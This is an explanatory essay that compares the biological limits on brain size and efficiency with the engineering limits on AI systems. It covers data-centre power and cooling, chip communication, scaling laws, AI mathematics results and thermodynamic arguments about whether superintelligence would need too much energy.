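Greater intelligence can also have practical returns, meaning an increase in what a person or a society can make and do. These need not follow the cognitive or fitness returns. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleagues regarded him as exceptionally intelligent even among the leading scientists of his time. His scientific output was far more than twice the average person's, although his brain was evidently not twice the average size. He had one child, so anyone who judged his intelligence by its effect on fitness would conclude that it was nearly worthless.

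How useful an ability is in practice also depends on what other people already know. An Ice Age hunter with von Neumann's brain might have made better traps, but he would have had no mathematics to build on and nobody to write to. This is one reason to be careful about treating human achievements as a measure of the human brain.

Yudkowsky sets out the following sceptical argument. Humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but there are many more humans, and they pass on what they learn. Once a species can accumulate knowledge, its power may increase enormously even if individual brains improve little. If gaining that ability can happen only once, an intelligence above the human level would not bring a similar leap in power.

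He replies that the step does not seem to have happened all at once, since writing already let people accumulate knowledge, yet the printing press was followed by further large gains. He adds that humans still share knowledge badly. A surgeon can't copy her skill into a student's head, and a society in which people could do that might be as far ahead of ours as ours is ahead of the chimpanzees'. But he concedes that going from no shared knowledge to a little could matter more than going from a little to a lot.

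A related suggestion is that humans have crossed a threshold above which a mind can understand anything, given enough time. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and some probably never could. With unlimited paper and patience, such a person could work through every step of a program that simulated von Neumann by hand, and still not understand linear algebra.

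He also concludes, more modestly, that the gains in intelligence separating humans from chimpanzees did not require a brain a hundred times as large, since human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is evidence against the view, held by some people, that each small gain in intelligence requires many times more computing hardware than the last. The comparison is little help in estimating how much a bigger brain of the same design would add, because the design changed as well.

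Someone building a machine to design medicines would have reason to stop adding computing power if it no longer improved the machine's thinking, or if better thinking no longer produced better medicines. She can't predict when either would happen from the size at which human brains stopped growing.

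## Which of these limits do artificial neural networks share?

An artificial neural network doesn't depend on food or a mother's body, but its builders must pay for electricity, remove heat and wait for signals to travel between chips. They can ease most of these limits within months or years by buying more equipment or changing its design. The table pairs each limit on brains with its closest counterpart in AI.

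| Limit on brains | Counterpart in neural networks | How builders can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | Electricity, and money for chips | More power stations, cheaper chips, better algorithms |
| Heat | Heat from chips | More cooling equipment |
| Wiring and slow signals | Data moving between chips | Faster links, or dividing the work differently |
| Birth canal | None, though larger models need more memory and cost more to run | More chips, or a smaller model with more training |
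| Long childhood | Training time and training data | More chips and better data, then copying the result |

The largest networks today are language models such as GPT and Claude. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each error leads to small adjustments in its parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

### Electricity and money

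Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, can supply 946 megawatts to its computing hardware, according to *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. That would power about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each. By November 2026, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was slightly larger at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

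Chips and neurons do different amounts of work with the same energy, so Colossus 2 does not necessarily do as much thinking as 47 million people. But a hominin had to run her brain on whatever food she and her helpers could find, while a company can buy as much power as a city uses (San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average).

Getting that much power to one place takes time because utilities have to build power stations and transmission lines. The company behind Colossus 2 shortened the wait by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice the current record.

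Money is the other limit. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, which works out to around $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running the hardware at full power would cost about $830 million a year before cooling. Electricity therefore costs much less than the chips and buildings, though a shortage of it can delay them.

A company should stop adding chips when the next ones would earn less than they cost. Brain growth may have stopped at a similar point, where a larger brain would no longer have led to more surviving offspring. Companies don't seem to have reached that point with chips yet. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it triples in about 11 months, whereas hominin brains took roughly three million years to triple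 in size.

### Heat

A leading AI chip gives off about 1,000 watts of heat, 50 times as much as a brain. Engineers usually remove this heat by pumping liquid through a metal plate attached to the chip. The liquid carries the heat to cooling equipment outside, which releases it into the air.

Blood cools the brain in much the same way, but it can warm by only about 1 °C before its oxygen runs out, and brain tissue may suffer damage at around 42 °C. Chips can work at 80 °C, and their coolant doesn't have to deliver oxygen. Water that warms by 10 °C as it passes a chip will carry away 1,000 watts at a flow of about 1.4 litres a minute, which is only about twice the flow of blood through a human brain.

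Cooling also uses electricity. Epoch AI estimates a site's peak power by multiplying the power of its computing hardware by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, Colossus 2 would need another 378 megawatts, mostly for cooling. Heat therefore makes computing more expensive, but builders can add cooling as they add chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that Colossus 2 had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of computing and enough power for about 900.

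### Moving data between chips

One Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). At 40% of that speed, it would take about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Developers therefore split the work among many thousands of chips, which have to exchange data.

Developers training large models usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how its copy should change, and the groups then average their results before the next step. Within a group, each chip may hold only part of the model, so the chips must also exchange data to complete each step.

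Adding chips speeds up the calculations but not necessarily the exchange of data. Suppose 10,000 chips take 10 seconds to do the calculations for each training step and another half a second to exchange data. With a million chips, the calculation would take a tenth of a second, but the exchange would still take half a second. The step would be only 17.5 times faster with 100 times as many chips, and the chips would spend most of it waiting for data. Using more text in each step would give them more to calculate, but beyond some point the extra text barely improves the adjustment to the network.

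Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated where these delays would limit training in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They calculated that in a three-month run, chips would begin to waste much of their capacity above about 10^28 operations, and that training would be infeasible above about 10^31. They added that larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers might allow much larger runs. These delays, like those in a large brain, reduce the benefit of growth before they make further growth impossible.

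### Memory and the cost of running a model

Neural networks have no equivalent of birth, because a model never has to pass through a narrow opening. If a model is too large for one chip, engineers can spread it across several.

Larger models need more memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Leading chips hold roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes each, so the model needs about 7 to 11 of them just to store its parameters. Many large models use a design known as mixture of experts, which activates only some of the parameters at a time and so reduces computation but not memory.

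The computation needed to run a model is also a reason to keep it small. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and producing text takes about two. So once a model has produced three times as many tokens as it trained on, running it has taken about as much computation as training it. A company with many users may therefore prefer a smaller model with more training, even if a larger one would be slightly better.

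This cost lasts as long as people use the model, so it is more like the energy a brain burns than the danger of birth.

### What a larger model gains

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. With a fixed amount of compute, builders who double the parameters can therefore train the model on only half as much text.

To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, as they describe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They measured each model's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. One of their formulas for it was:

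loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the avoidable loss. One shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the other shrinks as it trains on more text. Adding parameters without adding text soon reduces the loss very little, because the text term stays the same.

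The researchers concluded that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text.

The table starts with Chinchilla and applies the formula to larger models. The figures become less certain further down the table because they go far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

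| Compute compared with Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 |

This pattern is close to a power law, in which multiplying compute by ten always removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss, here about 29%. The returns diminish, since the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051 and the third by 0.036. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 100 times the compute. But the gains never reach zero, so the formula gives no size at which a larger model stops being better.

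It also doesn't show how much more capable a model becomes as its loss falls. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss is key to understanding progress in AI. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That loss is only 23% lower than GPT-3.5's, so a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large gain in ability.

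Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The table gives his figures, as quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
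|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The higher scores of o1 and o3 came mainly from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower. A power law for loss therefore describes only part of how computing power improves a model's abilities, much as brain volume is only loosely related to intelligence.

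### Training in place of childhood

Training takes months instead of two decades, but it uses far more words than any child hears or reads. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is nearly 5,000 times as many. This comparison covers only language, and a child also learns by seeing and touching. Training can still finish sooner because thousands of chips can process different texts at once, while a child's experiences come one after another.

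Training text could eventually run short. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had produced roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations.

Current training runs are far smaller than that. Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table compares this with what larger runs could use, assuming that chips work at 40% of their top speed for three months. The estimate of 2.5 million H100s comes from Epoch AI, which projected that the largest training run could use that many, or the equivalent in newer chips, within two years if the trend continued.

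| Training run or limit | Operations |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 |
| Three months on all of Colossus 2 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Three months on the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s | 8 × 10^27 |
| Delays between chips begin to waste much of their capacity | About 10^28 |
| Public text runs short at 20 tokens per parameter | 2.7 × 10^28 |

Neither text nor communication would have stopped Anthropic from using 100 times as much compute. Beyond that, both might become serious obstacles at around the same scale. They are soft limits, though, because a model can train on the same text more than once and learn from images and recordings. Reinforcement learning also produces new material to learn from, and it works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer quickly. Checking whether a business plan was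 good might take years.

Training has a great advantage over childhood because it doesn't have to be repeated for each new mind. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 2,000 gigabytes could be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in less than three minutes. The copy would have all the skills of the original, whereas a human expert's child has to learn them from the beginning.

Copying also spreads the cost of training. If a company spends a billion dollars to train a model and then runs a million copies, the training costs $1,000 per copy, so it can be worth spending much more on training one model than any family could spend on raising a child. For hominins, the benefits of a longer childhood had to outweigh its drawbacks within one person's life, apart from whatever she taught to others.

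Each copy of a model still needs chips and electricity while it runs. The copies also start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so a million of them are less varied than a million people. Developers can reduce this problem by training some copies further in law or chemistry, for example, and then copying those specialists.

### Better algorithms

The formula for loss describes one way of building and training a model. A better algorithm can lower the loss at every model size or help a model learn more from the same text. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in ability than growth in compute has. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test new ideas.

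OpenAI's loss figures show no sign that progress has levelled off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reached a similar conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A few months of faster progress don't show how long it will last, but they are hard to reconcile with a ceiling just above the level of earlier models.

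The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. The change came at about the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

It is hard to separate what algorithms contribute from what compute contributes, because some algorithms help mainly in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to train the better model, so the new algorithms seem about three times as efficient. But with only 10^25 operations, the new algorithms might do as well as the old ones with 2.5 × 10^25, which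 would make them 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain would come from using them in a larger model.

Measurements taken while compute is growing rapidly may overstate the returns to research on algorithms. Davidson thinks this error is probably small in practice, but it matters because AI systems might one day improve algorithms faster than anyone can build chips. Whether progress would then speed up or slow down depends on how quickly those returns diminish.

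Better algorithms and cheaper chips make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability. As long as greater ability still has value, cheaper computing makes larger networks worthwhile, just as more plentiful food could make larger brains worthwhile.

### Results beyond human mathematics

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

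The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 while working with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he published a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines.

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, including failures.

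Machines can therefore exceed human mathematical ability. It is harder to tell how much of the models' advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from speed, numbers or breadth of knowledge.

Speed explains some of their success. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, because a transistor can switch a billion times a second while a fast neuron fires about 100 times. That estimate allows for 1,000 transistor steps in a row to reproduce each firing. It describes what hardware might allow, and current language models are much slower than that because they have to move large amounts of data for every token.

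Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the OpenAI results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A person thinking at the speed of speech, 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, would need roughly 10 to 210 working days to think that many words. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on many of these problems, so speed alone can't account for the results.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every one of the 372 results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, so large teams of copies don't explain them either. Copying did let OpenAI try thousands of problems and publish the one in eleven that produced a result, whereas a mathematician might attempt a few dozen major problems in a career.

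Breadth of knowledge probably contributed a lot to the model's solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique from his own work that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. The model used this technique to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Few people know both areas well enough to see that it would help in each. One of the most important results in the set, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, also depended on combining two existing methods.

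None of this rules out better reasoning. A model that had memorised every paper would still have to recognise which ideas fit together and carry the argument through without a mistake. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results, so the model did not mostly rely on searching for exceptions. To separate breadth of knowledge from reasoning, researchers could give a model and a group of specialists the same unsolved problem in a narrow new field, with the same short list of papers.

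Even if most of a machine's advantage came from speed, copying and breadth, it would still exceed the human level, because slow nerve signals, long childhoods and short lives help limit what a human mathematician can do. A machine that reasoned no better than a good mathematician at each step, but knew every field and worked on 4,000 problems at once, could do things that no person can.

Practical uses may take longer to appear. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he expects some of their ideas to lead to useful ones once mathematicians understand them (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

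It may also be unusually easy for AI to surpass people at mathematics. Software can check proofs, which helps with training, and natural selection put little pressure on foragers to be good at abstract mathematics. Selection had far longer to improve the ability to recognise faces, cross rough ground or guess a rival's intentions, so people may be closer to the best possible performance at those tasks than at number theory.

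## Does the energy efficiency of the brain set a limit for machines?

A leading AI chip uses about 50 times as much power as a human brain. If evolution has made brains almost as efficient as physics allows, machines can surpass them only by using more energy. Surpassing them by a wide margin might then take more energy than anyone can supply. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) similarly argues that conventional computers will need a large amount of energy to go far beyond human performance.

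### The least energy a computation needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. A bit is a piece of information with two possible values, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. The least energy needed to erase one bit is the Landauer limit:

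energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, is enough for 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

How close the brain comes to this limit depends on what counts as erasing a bit. The table compares three ways of counting.

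| What erases a bit | Bits erased per second | Least power needed | Brain's 20 watts compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firing of a neuron erases one | 10^11 | 0.3 billionths of a watt | 70 billion times as much |
| Each signal at a synapse erases one | 10^14 | 0.3 millionths of a watt | 70 million times |
| Each of 6 × 10^18 operations erases 128 | 8 × 10^20 | 2.4 watts | 8 times |

The first row follows *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016), which used a finding that simple model neurons lose about one bit each time they fire. The second row assumes 2 × 10^14 synapses that each pass on a signal every two seconds. The last row comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which treats the brain as if it did high-precision arithmetic. It also counts only 3 watts of the brain's power as computing and communication, so it puts the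 brain at 1.26 times the limit.

Sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 140,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, according to estimates from Karbowski (2024) in *Information thermodynamics*.

### Why the practical minimum is higher

A computer also has to stop its bits from changing by accident. If a barrier of energy *E* holds a bit in place, the random jostling of molecules flips it with a probability of roughly e^(−*E* ÷ *kT*). The bit flips about once in 40 tries with a barrier of about 5 times the Landauer limit, and about once in 20 million billion tries with a barrier of 54 times the limit.

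Jacob Cannell uses this range of energies in *Brain Efficiency* to argue that the brain is close to the practical limit. He divides the brain's energy needs into wiring and synapses.

For the wiring, he treats an axon or a metal wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy of one bit to pass a signal on. This gives 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

He treats each signal at a synapse as a multiplication with 8 bits of precision, enough to tell 256 levels apart. A synapse represents a level by the number of charged particles that cross it, and that number varies randomly. With 100,000 particles, it varies by about 316, or one part in 316, which is just precise enough. At the low end of his energy range, moving that many particles takes about 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. For 10^14 to 10^15 signals a second, the total is again roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.

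These add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, so on his assumptions it uses 5 to 50 times the practical minimum.

Cannell was arguing mainly against Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than the physical limit. That would let engineers match the brain and then make their hardware a million times more efficient. If Cannell is right, they will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, so progress should then slow. Cannell does not claim that machines can't surpass people. He estimated that, with the right algorithms, about 1,000 AI chips could already run 1,000 brain-sized minds, using roughly a kilowatt for each.

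### Objections from physics

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step of Cannell's calculation. A high energy barrier protects a stored bit, but a machine can in principle recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, and only an amount equal to the Landauer limit has to become heat. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers with less than 0.32 electronvolts of energy, compared with Cannell's estimate of about 6,000 for a synapse. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

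Cannell replied that recovering the energy requires reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, and that hardly anyone is working on it. He agreed that he should have specified every time that he meant conventional computers. This matters because a limit on conventional computers applies only to what engineers currently know how to build, while a thermodynamic limit would also apply to whatever they invent next.

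Cannell's minimum for wiring, about 10 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, is doubtful even for conventional equipment. Ege Erdil suggested testing it on a real cable, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the result. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying 1 watt of signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can transmit up to 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

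A cable that thick would not fit on a chip, but it shows that the minimum is not a law of physics. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the contest, explained why a short metal wire can't be treated as a row of segments. The voltage rises along the whole wire at almost the same time, so no segment has to copy a bit from its neighbour. An axon does renew its signal along the way, so the segment model may suit nerves better than metal wires. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical after the contest.

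Cannell also argued that heat stops the brain from being smaller. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 900 °C. But his formula applies to objects that lose heat only by radiation, as in empty space, whereas brains and chips lose heat mainly by conduction to blood or coolant. Cannell said he had used the formula only as a starting point and that his main conclusions did not depend on it. A smaller brain would still need more cooling per square centimetre of surface, but AI chips already give off about 1,000 times as much heat per square centimetre as the brain's surface would.

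### Efficient hardware and efficient thinking

A brain could use very little energy for each signal and still need far too many signals to solve a problem. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of 1,000 items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. In an hour, a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt processor that finishes in 100 microseconds uses 0.01 joules, about one seven-millionth as much.

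Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers. He claims only that it is efficient at tasks that mattered in evolution, above all vision. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between brain areas. He doubts that any method could use far fewer.

But a method that takes more steps in a row could need less work overall. A commenter on his article imagines a method of recognising images that needs far fewer operations in total but 1,000 steps in a row. At 10 milliseconds a step, a brain would take ten seconds to recognise a leopard, so evolution could not have used this method. A chip could do the steps in well under a millisecond. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and the brain's efficiency is not evidence against it.

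Byrnes adds that developers don't need efficient chips at first. They could reach human-level ability on huge banks of chips that use hundreds of kilowatts, then improve the code, train for longer or add more chips. Another commenter says that birds fly a long way on few calories, but planes get there faster because jet fuel is easy to get.

### The case that superintelligence needs too much power

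Some researchers have used energy to argue that machines will not surpass people soon. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity uses. Sandberg calculated that this implies about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. He also pointed out that anyone can get any power estimate by choosing the number of operations.

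Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint, took their number from a simulation of brain tissue. Their formula is:

power needed = power of a brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

In their formula, a brain uses 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work. *G* is the number of people the machine has to outthink, which they put at 8 million, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them. They set *s* at 3, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size.

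The estimate of *f* uses figures from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, whose computer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons in fine detail. Scaled up to a human brain, that is 2.7 gigawatts. The computer also took more than eight hours to simulate one second, and multiplying again to allow for this brought the estimate of *f* to 2.7 × 10^14.

The calculation of *f* contains two arithmetic errors. Eight hours is about 29,000 times as long as a second, not 300,000 times, and 2.7 gigawatts is 225 million times 12 watts, not 900 million times. Correcting both errors gives an *f* of about 6.5 × 10^12.

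| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as capable as 8 million people | 78 trillion gigawatts | 1.9 trillion gigawatts |
| Three times as capable as one person, with a model 1,000 times more efficient | 10,000 gigawatts | 230 gigawatts |

The United States can generate about 1,200 gigawatts, so the optimistic case needs about a fifth of that capacity instead of eight times the total.

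Even the corrected figures would make superintelligence impractical for now, but they assume that a machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Simpler models of neurons already cast doubt on this assumption. Sandberg notes that a standard model of the currents in a neuron takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while one by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour that matters.

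### What current models use

Today's AI models are a more direct test because they do useful mental work without simulating a brain. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task. The last column of the table shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Range | Brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 1 minute |
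| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1 to 34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60 to 290 | 7.5 hours |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41 to 1,200 | 16 hours |

The estimate of the energy an AI model uses for a short answer is fairly secure. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo and colleagues, 2026) puts the median at 0.31 watt-hours, excluding the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) includes a share of that energy and gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot.

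The figures for agents are much less certain. The 150 watt-hours comes from one heavy user, Zeke Hausfather, who analysed eight weeks of his own records in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 requests led to more than 14,000 runs of the model and used about 170 kilowatt-hours. About 96% of the text the model processed was earlier material being processed again at each step, and no company has published how much energy this repeated processing takes.

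Even so, these figures are far below the power needed to simulate a brain. In Stiefel and Coggan's optimistic case, after correction, a simulation that matches one person would use 78 gigawatts. The 150 watt-hours that an agent uses for a whole programming task would run that simulation for 7 millionths of a second.

Stiefel and Coggan say that a machine must match the highest human abilities, and they could object that writing programs falls short of these. The mathematical problems that OpenAI's model solved are a harder test. One estimate in Bahi's database is 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens of output. At Leech's estimate of 1 to 20 million tokens, each result would have taken 2 to 39 kilowatt-hours. If the failed attempts used as much energy as the successful ones, the total is 21 to 430 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for six weeks to two and a half years. The unreleased model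 may well use more energy per token, but it would have to use millions of times more for the assumption to hold.

So current models may use more or less energy than a brain for the same work, depending on the task, but the difference is far smaller than a trillionfold. The comparison also favours the brain because it leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body, which the brain needs to work. A whole person uses roughly 100 watts, so 150 watt-hours would sustain a programmer for about an hour and a half.

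### When energy would limit intelligence

Efficiency matters mainly for what AI costs and how fast its use can grow. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 150-watt-hour task costs 1.5 cents. Cannell puts the power and cooling for one of his brain-sized minds at about $2,000 a year, far less than a salary. But Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks and asked 20 short questions a day, they would use about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. More efficient models would let the same power stations serve more people, and efficiency is improving quickly. Google reported that the energy for its median text request fell 33-fold in a year.

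Energy would limit how intelligent a machine could become only if each gain in ability took many times more energy than the last. Suppose a machine as able as a person uses 1 kilowatt, and each further step in ability takes ten times as much. After nine steps, the machine would use 1 terawatt, about a third of the world's electricity, and a tenth step would take more than the world produces. If each step only doubled the energy, the world's electricity would be enough for 31 steps.

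Better chips and algorithms would raise this limit. Making computation 1,000 times more efficient would add three steps in the first case and about ten in the second. The switches in a modern computer use about 10^-17 joules each time they operate, over 3,000 times the Landauer limit, although conventional chips can't close the whole gap because they have to be reliable. Energy would set a firm limit only if chips and algorithms both stopped improving while each step in ability still took a great deal of energy.
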